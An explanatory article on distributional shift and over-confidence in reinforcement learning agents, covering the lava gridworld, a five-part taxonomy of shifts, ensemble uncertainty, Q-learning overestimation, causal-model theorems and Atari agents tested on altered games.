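# Distributional shift and over-confident reinforcement learning policies

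## What can change between training and use, and what over-confidence means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Training usually happens somewhere convenient, such as a simulator or a fixed set of game levels, and the agent then operates somewhere else. Distributional shift is a difference between the process that generated the agent's training experience and the process that generates its experience in use.

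After a shift, the agent may perform worse. It may also be over-confident, meaning that it keeps acting or predicting with a certainty its results no longer justify. An agent that performs badly can hand control to a person or a simpler rule if it signals doubt, but an over-confident one gives nobody a reason to step in.

### The lava gridworld

The "lava world", one of the toy environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017), illustrates most of the vocabulary. The agent stands on one cell of a grid and must reach a goal cell without stepping into a lake of lava. The state, s, is the full situation at a given moment (where the agent, the lava, the walls and the goal are). The observation, o, is what the agent receives, here a matrix with one number for each cell. The agent takes an action, a (left, right, up or down), and the environment moves to a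 next state, s′, and gives a reward, r. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for entering the goal. An episode is one attempt and lasts at most 100 steps.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The return is the total reward over an episode. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps collects 50 − 10 = 40, and one that pushes against a wall until time runs out collects −100. Many algorithms discount later rewards, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1 (0.99 in this case). A value estimate is the agent's prediction of the return it will get from its current situation. Some algorithms estimate a value for each possible action and take the action with the highest value.

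Leike and colleagues trained agents on one map, then tested them with the bridge across the lava moved one cell up or down at random. They used two algorithms that were recent at the time: Rainbow, which learns action values, and A2C, which adjusts action probabilities directly. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 on the test map and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents received the lava's new position, since the observation covered every cell, but what they had learned on the first map did not carry over to the second.

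A policy could pass this test by reacting to the lava it observes, or by learning a cautious route that stays as far from the lava as the training map allows. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not train agents on many variants of the map, because the test map would then hardly count as new. But training on more maps does not fully solve the problem. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on up to 1,000 different maps of a similar five-by-five lava grid, and a standard value-learning agent still walked into lava on maps it had not seen.

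Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later used the lava world to test four language models from 2025. They gave the models the grid as text and a list of actions, but did not state the goal. The models' average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, where a good score is about 40. None of the four had trained on the original map, so these scores measure skill at an unfamiliar task, not a fall in performance from training to test. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models in the lava world by reinforcement learning. These models did well, and their validation scores rose along with their training scores.

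### Five things that can change

"The environment changed" is too vague to be of much use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into five parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o∣s) · p(a∣s,o) · p(s′∣s,a) · p(r∣s,a,s′)

The left side is the joint probability of the state, observation, action, next state and reward in one step. The vertical bar means "given". The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the observation has no separate influence on the reward. The first factor is independent of the others only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the step before it.

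A distributional shift then requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. A learned controller for home heating could meet all five.

| Component | Factor | A change the heating controller might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) | Training runs always began at 15 °C. The owners come back from a winter holiday to a house at 5 °C. |
| Observation mechanism | p(o∣s) | Someone moves the thermometer next to a radiator, and the same room now gives a higher reading. |
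| Policy implementation | p(a∣s,o) | The maker puts the same network on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers, and some choices flip. |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′∣s,a) | The owners fit better windows, and the same burst of heat warms the room more. |
| Reward mechanism | p(r∣s,a,s′) | The evening electricity price goes up, and the same heating earns less reward. |

Researchers classify the moved bridge in the lava world differently. Wibowo and colleagues treat it as a change in p(s), because they count any layout that stays fixed from the start of an episode as part of the initial state. Çağatan and Zhao describe the same test as one of changed dynamics. Both readings are defensible, because the label depends on what the state includes. If the state records only the agent's own position, the transition dynamics have changed, since the same step from the same cell now ends in lava. If the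 state includes the whole map, the rules of movement are unchanged and only the starting map is new. It is therefore worth checking how each study defines the state before comparing two that claim to test "a change in dynamics".

Which component changes matters because a policy can tolerate a change in one and fail badly under a change in another. Wibowo and colleagues collect results from an existing benchmark in which PPO, a widely used algorithm, controls a simulated running robot. PPO earned a return of 5,751 without disturbance, 901 with random noise on its observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same nominal size on its actions, which counts as a change in dynamics. The comparison is rough because equal noise settings need not be equally severe disturbances, but it still shows that a claim of being "robust to distributional shift" is incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

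Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored the camera image. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods. A check based only on how often each observation occurs would miss both changes, at least until the agent moved and the image shifted in the wrong direction.

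### Before use, during use, or only in the data

When conditions change between training and use, the conditions of use are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ from those represented in training. This happens when a heating controller trained in one house is installed in another, and it happened to the lava agent. When conditions change while the agent is operating, as when the owners replace the windows in January, the environment is non-stationary. Both can happen to the same system. Moving objects alone do not make an environment non-stationary. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule involve no shift, but replacing that rule with random moves does.

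The data can change even when none of the five mechanisms does. Early in training, a lava agent wanders around its starting cell. Later it spends much of its time near the bridge. Logs from the two periods would contain very different states, but only because the agent's policy changed as it learned. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a distributional shift. Other researchers use the term for a related gap between the states in a fixed set of recorded data and the states a policy reaches after learning from that data.

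The narrower usage distinguishes between causes, but an agent can face unfamiliar situations even when the rules stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a policy can itself change the situations it encounters. The same work adds that a difference between distributions does not establish failure, because the difference may involve features that are irrelevant to the task.

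### Doing badly and being too sure

The distinction between performing poorly and being wrongly confident goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, which has a chapter on distributional change. The chapter sets two aims for a system in new conditions: it should often perform well, and it should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. The gridworlds followed a year later and tested the first aim. In 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness and monitoring separately among four unsolved problems of AI safety, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents their list alongside the 2016 one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) paired particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, and the five-part taxonomy followed in 2026.

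Measuring over-confidence requires an output that indicates how certain the system is and a record of results to compare it with. There are three common choices.

One is how concentrated the action probabilities are. Many policies produce a probability for each action, and the usual summary is entropy, H = −Σ π(a∣s) log₂ π(a∣s), where π(a∣s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) uses entropy to measure confidence. With the four actions of the lava world, an even spread gives 2 bits, while putting 97% on one action and 1% on each of the others gives about 0.24 bits.

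A policy that has found the only safe route should concentrate its probability on it, so low entropy alone is not a fault. A policy is over-confident when the action it favours turns out wrong much more often than its probability implies. *XQCfD* (2026), which concerns agents that start from recorded demonstrations, describes a neural network's output outside its training data as undefined, and proposes that a policy should spread its probabilities evenly there.

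Entropy also needs a baseline because its maximum depends on how many actions are available. It can reach 5 bits with 32 actions but only 4 bits with 16, so an uncertain choice among few actions can have lower entropy than a sound choice among many. *STAPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, therefore compares each entropy with what is normal for the same state. A policy also visits different states as it learns, which makes comparisons over time harder to interpret. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) addresses this by having every version of a policy score the same 200 recorded runs.

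For some agents the measure provides very little information. By the end of training, Rainbow took its highest-valued action 99% of the time and a random one otherwise, because its designers had set the rate of random moves to 1%. Its action probabilities were therefore extremely concentrated whether the action values were far apart or almost tied.

The second form of over-confidence is a value estimate above the realised return. If an agent predicts 40 at the start of an episode and collects −60, the gap is 100 points. A single gap may be bad luck, so the comparison needs averages over many episodes, with the same discounting for the estimate and the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that more flexible function approximators, such as those used in deep learning, can make larger errors at unseen states and so overestimate more. It also notes that a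 uniform overestimate may not harm the policy, because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change which action has the highest value.

In the third form of over-confidence, a system's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. This definition applies to systems that attach a probability to an answer, such as classifiers and many language models. About 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right, so if only 60% are, the system is over-confident by 30 percentage points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors.

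None of these can be inferred from a fall in return. Two agents could each average −72.5 on the shifted lava map when only the second is over-confident. The first might spread its probabilities almost evenly across directions and predict a return of about −70, while the second puts 97% on one direction and predicts 40. Behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a program that always takes its top-ranked action will run straight at the lava even if it only slightly prefers that action. Leike and colleagues reported returns and described behaviour, but published no action probabilities or value estimates from the test map. Their result shows that the agents performed very poorly after the shift, but not whether they were over-confident.

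Average return can mislead even as a measure of performance. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that each have an average return of 10 while conditions gradually worsen. One starts with the highest return and finishes with the lowest, but the average does not show this decline.

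### Estimating what a system has not learned

To signal doubt at the right moment, an agent needs some estimate of its own ignorance. Uncertainty due to this ignorance is called epistemic, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. For example, another of the DeepMind gridworlds has a cell that stops the agent with 50% probability, and no amount of practice will let the agent predict whether the next visit will stop it. Uncertainty about where the bridge lies on a new map, and what to do about it, is epistemic because the agent could learn both from more experience.

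The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree. The networks start from different random weights and usually train on the data in a different order. Training pushes all of them towards the same answer where the data determine it. Elsewhere it doesn't, so their answers may differ. For value estimates, the measure of disagreement is the standard deviation across the networks.

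*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) explains that an ensemble's average answer can look equally unsure whether its members disagree or are each unsure. Suppose two networks choose between left and right. The average is 50–50 if one network puts all its probability on left and the other puts all of it on right, but also if both networks give 50–50. The first case reveals missing knowledge, while the second may correctly reflect an outcome that is random. Measuring the disagreement between members distinguishes the two cases, because it is large in the first and zero in the second.

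In an early demonstration from image recognition, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on shapes unlike any digit. An unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one may therefore cause no disagreement.

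The scatter in a standard ensemble comes from random differences in training, as *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) stresses, and no member measures whether an input resembles the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that when members have converged on much the same solution, the ensemble shows little uncertainty even if their shared answer is wrong. Networks that have all learned the same shortcut (a cue that goes with success in training but is not what makes an action right) will agree on it.

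Early evidence from reinforcement learning was mixed. Kenton and colleagues trained nine value networks on their lava grids and used the average to choose actions, which reduced the number of deaths on new maps. In one example, an agent using just one of the networks would have stepped into the lava, but the agent using the average avoided it. The same approach did not significantly reduce deaths in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, where a jump can make death unavoidable several steps before the agent lands in the lava. In that game, disagreement between the value estimates was more useful for warning of danger than for choosing actions. With five agents trained on ten levels, using the spread of their value estimates as well as the average made it easier to predict a fall one step ahead. The spread helped less over a window of ten steps, and less still when the agents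 had trained on more levels.

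## Why reward training does not teach a policy when to doubt itself

Reward training makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. The return has no term for how sure the agent was, so the agent can learn caution only where caution increases reward. Caution often brings no extra reward during training, because an agent that has practised the same levels thousands of times seldom meets a situation where hedging works better than acting on its best guess.

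### How a fully observed task becomes partly observed

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters unambiguously. The robot can learn to read the training zoos' maps perfectly, so reward training favours using the map. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would have done better to peek.

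The task hides nothing, because the map shows where the otters are. The robot just doesn't know how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden part of the world. Let D be the training experience. Many environments are consistent with D, and P(M∣D) is the probability, given D, that the true one is M. At the start of each episode, chance picks an M from this distribution. The agent acts in M until the episode ends, and it observes the state s but never the identity of M. The full state is thus the pair (M, s), of which the agent receives only s. Researchers call a task of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP. The expected return of a policy π at test time equals its return in that task:

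J(π) = Σ P(M∣D) · J_M(π)

The sum runs over all possible environments, and J_M(π) is the return that π would earn in M. The equation assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior distribution used to compute P(M∣D). Even if no mechanism has changed and the new zoos come from the same source as the old ones, the problem still arises when the training set contains too few zoos.

Standard training optimizes a policy for a single environment made up of the training levels. When an agent observes the full state, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so memory and randomness bring no extra reward. In the epistemic POMDP, both can increase reward. Earlier events in an episode are evidence about M, the environment the agent is in, and a good policy uses that evidence.

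Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. They trained a value-learning agent, DQN, on 10,000 pictures. When tested on new pictures, it either guessed correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses.

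Suppose the training experience supports three labels for a new picture: shirt with probability 0.6, coat with 0.3 and dress with 0.1. If we ignore the time limit, four strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 1 in 60% of cases; never succeeds in the other 40% |
| Guess shirt, then coat, then dress | 1.5 |
| Best random policy without memory | about 2.7 |
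| Guess at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 3 |

Trying the labels from most to least likely takes an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 guesses. An agent without memory can't do this, because it sees the same picture each time and so its action probabilities stay the same. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct, and Σ p(y)/π(y) overall. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice makes π(y) proportional to the square root of p(y). Here the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the average is (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)² ≈ 2.7 guesses. The best memoryless policy therefore chooses "shirt" less than half the time, even though "shirt" is 60% likely. Because action probabilities can differ from beliefs for good reason, a policy's entropy can be a poor measure of its confidence.

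Once an agent has memorised the labels of its training pictures, its first guess is right and the episode ends, so a habit of repeating wrong guesses does not reduce its reward in training. Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the next label on the list after each mistake. All three did equally well in training, but both variants beat DQN on new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues measured only returns, so their results do not show whether DQN was over-confident about its wrong labels.

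A cautious action can be the best choice for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, even if some other action would be better in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action earns 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, the second earns the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. An agent that can't remember earlier rewards should stay put, since each of the other actions averages −0.5. But an agent that knew its environment would never stay put, so no combination of the best policies for A and B would include staying put. Asking a person for help is similar, because it slightly lowers reward in every environment and an agent with full knowledge would not need it.

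The right amount of randomness in a policy depends on how much the agent has left to learn about its situation, so making the policy more random isn't a general remedy for over-confidence. For example, a maze solver should act decisively in familiar mazes and explore in unfamiliar ones. Many algorithms add a bonus for high entropy, but this bonus doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such methods can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

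Newer results from Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, fit this account in one game but not in all. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games and tested the same networks on 100 new levels, both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In Miner, sampling scored 5.93 and taking the top action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 earned by pressing buttons at random. In Fruitbot, taking the top action did better (25.79 against 22.89), and in Heist, sampling scored about the same as pressing buttons at random.

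Keshari suggests that the Miner agent that always takes its top action may keep repeating a failed route, as DQN repeated its label, but does not isolate the cause. The Miner policy had 77% of the maximum entropy, so the network spread probability over several buttons, and the evaluator reduced this to one by always taking the most probable action. The 77% figure overstates the policy's doubt, since about two thirds of the entropy was spread over buttons with identical effects.

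### Different rules, the same reward

Reward training also can't distinguish between two rules that produce the same actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which concerns robots that follow instructions, writes the intended policy as π(A∣U,T) and the shortcut policy as π(A∣U,Z), where A is the action, T the instructed task, U the visual information the task requires, and Z an irrelevant visual cue. Suppose every training scene with the instruction "pick up the cup" has a red tablecloth, and every scene with "pick up the bowl" has a blue one. A robot that follows the instruction and a robot that follows the tablecloth then take the same actions and earn the same returns. Their actions differ only in a scene that breaks this pairing, such as a request for the cup with a blue tablecloth.

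Reward alone does not determine which rule the network learns. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a network can learn to rely on a cue that is easier to learn, even when the intended feature better predicts the right action. The agent also has no reason to hesitate when it uses such a shortcut in the crossed scene, because the tablecloth is familiar and the rule based on it indicates an action as clearly as before.

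Like agents trained on Atari games and CoinRun, language models have learned shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which suit a code interpreter. Reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, every factual question carried the same irrelevant piece of text, such as a tag resembling a web-index label. The paper then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without that text.

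The model searched the web on 40.1% of simple arithmetic word problems with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only the final answers would have missed most of the change. This reward does not penalize a useless search as long as the answer is right. When Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge each tool call and deducted half a point for unnecessary ones, the effect almost disappeared.

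The cue did not have to be perfectly reliable. Yang and colleagues tested a different cue, an instruction about answer format, and varied how often it accompanied search questions in training. On harder mathematics problems, the cue raised needless searches by 21.7 points when it had accompanied 100% of search questions and by 11.7 points at 80%, but did not raise them at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold may not replicate. The shortcut also appeared only for search, the tool that the model had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed flat, and code-related cues attached to those problems produced no comparable effect. Models may therefore learn more shortcuts as their performance improves. Yang and colleagues measured the model's behaviour, but not how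 confident it was that a search was necessary.

### The highest of many uncertain estimates

Agents that learn action values can become over-confident with no new level and no misleading cue. Q-learning, the classic method of this kind, moves the value of an action towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of a′, the action with the highest Q in the next state. Every Q is an estimate with some error, and the highest one is likely to be an overestimate.

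Suppose ten untried actions are each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten has an expected value of about 1.54. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on this overestimate that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. The bound grows slowly for one agent but becomes large for teams, because each extra member multiplies the number of joint actions.

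The error then spreads. With γ at 0.99, overestimating one state's value by 1.54 adds about 1.52 to the target for the action that led there. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment that added zero-mean random noise to the value estimates in the target. Q-learning settled on values above the true ones. The noise hardly affected SARSA, a related method that averages over the actions the policy would take instead of picking the highest value. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates and finds that taking the maximum can amplify overestimates. These are upper bounds, so individual training runs need not follow the pattern.

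Experience corrects over-estimates slowly. When an agent tries an over-rated action, it receives the action's real reward and lowers its estimate. For a simple task with k actions and rewards of standard deviation σ, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the expected over-estimate after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many episodes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try the over-rated action, so the error may remain.

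Over-estimation occurs even when the rules of the environment stay fixed, whereas a change in the rules can cut the return without changing the value estimates. For example, an agent on the original lava map might predict a return of 42 and average 40. After the bridge moves, it might still predict 42 but average −60. The gap between prediction and result is now 102 points, but 2 of those points were there before the move, so attributing the whole gap to the shift would overstate its effect. A shift can also make over-estimation worse, because the maximum is then taken over value estimates that have larger errors in unfamiliar states.

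### What doing well under many shifts requires

An agent can cope with a single shift by luck or by a narrow trick, but neither is enough to cope with every shift in a broad class. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in the class, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. Its errors vanish when δ is 0 and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

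An agent's decisions can reveal its model of the world. For example, if an agent loses 1 point of reward for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone then tells the agent that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the new chance is p + (1 − p)q. An ideal agent that starts to carry the umbrella at q = 1/16 must be acting as if p were 20%, because 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25. Richens and Everitt's proof applies this kind of test to every variable that affects the reward, including variables the agent can't observe.

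The theorem's assumptions are strong. The class of shifts contains every "local intervention", a change that sets or transforms one variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent receives a correct description of each shift. Its action must not influence the variables that determine its reward, which rules out most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, and the theorem does not cover a small set of finely balanced environments.

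The theorem implies far less about an agent that copes with only a few shifts, which Richens and Everitt expect to have some causal knowledge but less than the full model. For example, a heating controller that handles any misplacement of its thermometer may still contain no information about how windows affect a room. The theorem also doesn't show that reward training will produce a causal model, since the training data may not determine one. Nor does it explain how an agent detects a shift. Its agents can read what has changed, whereas a controller with a perfect model of the old house might never detect that the owners had replaced the windows.

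Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to tasks in which actions affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many shifts with many goals in one fixed, fully observed environment. For an agent that can pursue up to n goals in sequence with a relative failure rate of at most δ, they bound the error in each recovered transition probability P by

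√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, which a shift can make common. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action do not need such a model.

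*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret, whereas earlier theorems required good performance on every goal. It also covers agents that act at random or see only part of the state. The paper acknowledges that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

### More variety, memory, ensembles and pessimism

More varied training directly addresses the shortage of experience. With enough zoos, the robot zookeeper would learn to read maps reliably, and engineers randomise friction and textures in robot simulators for a similar reason. More practice on the same material is no substitute for variety. When Keshari extended training in Heist from 8 million to 25 million steps on the same 200 levels, with more copies of the game running in parallel, the return on those levels rose to 6.94, about twice that of random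 play. On new levels the return was 3.00, slightly below the 3.15 that random play earned. Training must also separate the features that the policy might confuse. A thousand more kitchens would not help the robot in the tablecloth example if the red cloth always came with the cup.

Memory lets an agent learn from a failure within the same episode. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats an unannounced change in dynamics as hidden information, and argues that networks with memory can in principle handle it like other forms of partial observability. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) goes further by keeping a joint probability distribution over the current state and the agent's possible environments, so that surprising results change the estimates of both. But training must still reward a network for using its memory. In the guessing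 game, an agent that has memorised every training label never reaches a second guess, so it would get no practice at changing its answer after a mistake.

An ensemble can supply a reason for doubt if its members learn from different data. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalised each one for departing from the group's combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one member favours. On new levels, the ensemble did better than PPO in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels to train on, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, while the ensemble avoided the decline. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO in Maze, but by less. The method would still not protect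 against a shortcut present in every selection of levels.

The usual remedy for over-estimated values is pessimism or averaging. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes methods that average several value estimates and others that take the lowest. In the example with ten worthless actions, averaging four independent estimates of each action would halve the errors and cut the expected maximum from 1.54 to 0.77. Offline methods often also subtract a penalty wherever ensemble members disagree.

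*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested this pessimism against the approach of Ghosh and colleagues. In its simplest experiment, an agent chose 100 times between two slot machines but had records only for the first, which paid out half the time. The ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, and with a large enough penalty the agent never tried the second, however well it paid. An agent with memory and no penalty tried the second machine briefly and then settled on the better one. This agent lost a little when the second machine was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

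Over-estimation came back when Ni and colleagues removed the penalty in simulated control tasks. They reduced it by having the agent imagine long sequences of steps with its learned models before relying on a value estimate. At a discount of 0.99, a value estimate keeps 95% of its weight in the target when it is 5 steps ahead, but only about 5% when it is 300 steps ahead. Errors accumulate over long imagined sequences, so the method stops a sequence when the models disagree too much. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, with the best results to date on seven. Its advantage was clearest where the records came from poor behaviour, because an agent that stays close to such records has little worth copying. In all these tests the agent acted in the environment that had produced its records, so the tests measure how it handles missing data, and the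 method could still fail if the environment's rules changed.

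## Atari agents tested on easier versions of their games

Researchers have trained agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, for more than a decade, and many of these agents now outscore people. Researchers usually train and test an agent on exactly the same version of a game, so a high score could reflect either skill or habits that suit only that version. In 2018, Machado and colleagues addressed one such habit, memorising a sequence of button presses, by making the console sometimes repeat the previous action. In the same year, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN agents in one of a game's built-in modes and tested them in others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that such agents often overfit to the version they trained on.

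Most tests of this kind made the game harder. An agent that scored lower may have relied on a shortcut that the change broke, or it may have understood the game well enough but lacked the skill for the harder version. People also score lower on harder games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made most of their altered games easier for people. A player who crosses a road by watching for gaps in the traffic should do at least as well when the traffic stops. If an agent does worse, difficulty is a poor explanation, and it becomes more likely that the agent relied on something the change removed.

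### Editing a running game

The researchers change the console's memory while the game runs, because the games' source code is not openly available. They use a tool they had described a year earlier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* that particular memory cells hold the positions, colours and speeds of the objects on screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road for points, one group of cells holds the cars' colours and another controls their movement. Writing zero to every colour cell turns all the cars black, and writing the same number to every movement cell makes them travel side by side.

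Other edits take more work. Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game stores the opponent's paddle position in two cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 50 does nothing, because the program replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. To create an opponent that stands still after hitting the ball, the tool works out the ball's direction by comparing its position with its position one step earlier. While the ball travels towards the agent, the tool keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it hit the ball. The opponent can move again once the agent returns the ball.

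In the five-part scheme for shifts, recolouring the cars changes the observation mechanism, while freezing the paddle changes the transition dynamics. The agent receives no new training in either case, and its only information about the change comes from the screen.

### The paddle that stands in for the ball

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle tracks the ball, so an agent can return the ball either by watching it or by watching the opponent's paddle and moving its own to the same height. As in the tablecloth example, the two strategies earn nearly the same reward in training.

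Suppose heights run from 0 to 100, and the opponent hits the ball at height 30 so that it will reach the agent's side at 80. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball and also ends up near 80, so an agent that copies the paddle arrives in roughly the right place. In the altered game, known as Lazy Enemy, the opponent's paddle stays at 30 while the ball travels. An agent that copies it also goes to 30 and misses the ball by 50, even though the ball is visible throughout. The altered game has no new objects or colours, only an unfamiliar combination of positions.

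The score in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. In the 2024 experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained on the original game averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, a loss of about 21 points to 8. Agents that trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game was learnable and no harder for the algorithm. The first group therefore failed because of what they had learned.

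Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, would not have revealed the problem. For these agents, the maps highlight both paddles and the ball, as an observer would expect from an agent that plays properly. A map can show that the opponent's paddle affects the decision, but not how the agent uses it. Freezing or hiding that paddle breaks its link with the ball, which shows whether the agent relies on that link.

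These experiments measured scores, not confidence, so they do not show whether the agents were over-confident. PPO networks produce action probabilities and a value estimate, and an experimenter could have recorded both during the same games. The published scores show a serious loss of performance and, in Pong, a good explanation for it.

### Stopped cars and shifted shields

In one variation of Freeway, every car is stopped, so the chicken can walk across safely, yet Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents failed at it. The agents had learned to cross among moving cars, and the result suggests that they had tied their movements to the pattern of traffic. Scores also fell in milder variations. The 2024 PPO agents dropped from 31.4 points to 20.4 when all the cars travelled at the same speed, and to 24.6 when all the cars were the same colour.

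In Space Invaders, the player fires at descending aliens from behind shields that absorb missiles. The 2025 study includes variations that shift the shields without changing the game's aim or scoring. Someone who looks for the shields can adjust at once, but an agent that has learned to stand and fire at particular places on the screen may hit a shield or be left without cover. In the 2024 study, removing the shields cut PPO's score by about a third, though agents trained without shields scored higher than the original agents ever had.

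The 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues compared the agents with a few people, at least three for each game. The people practised the original game and then played both versions.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO agents, altered game | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
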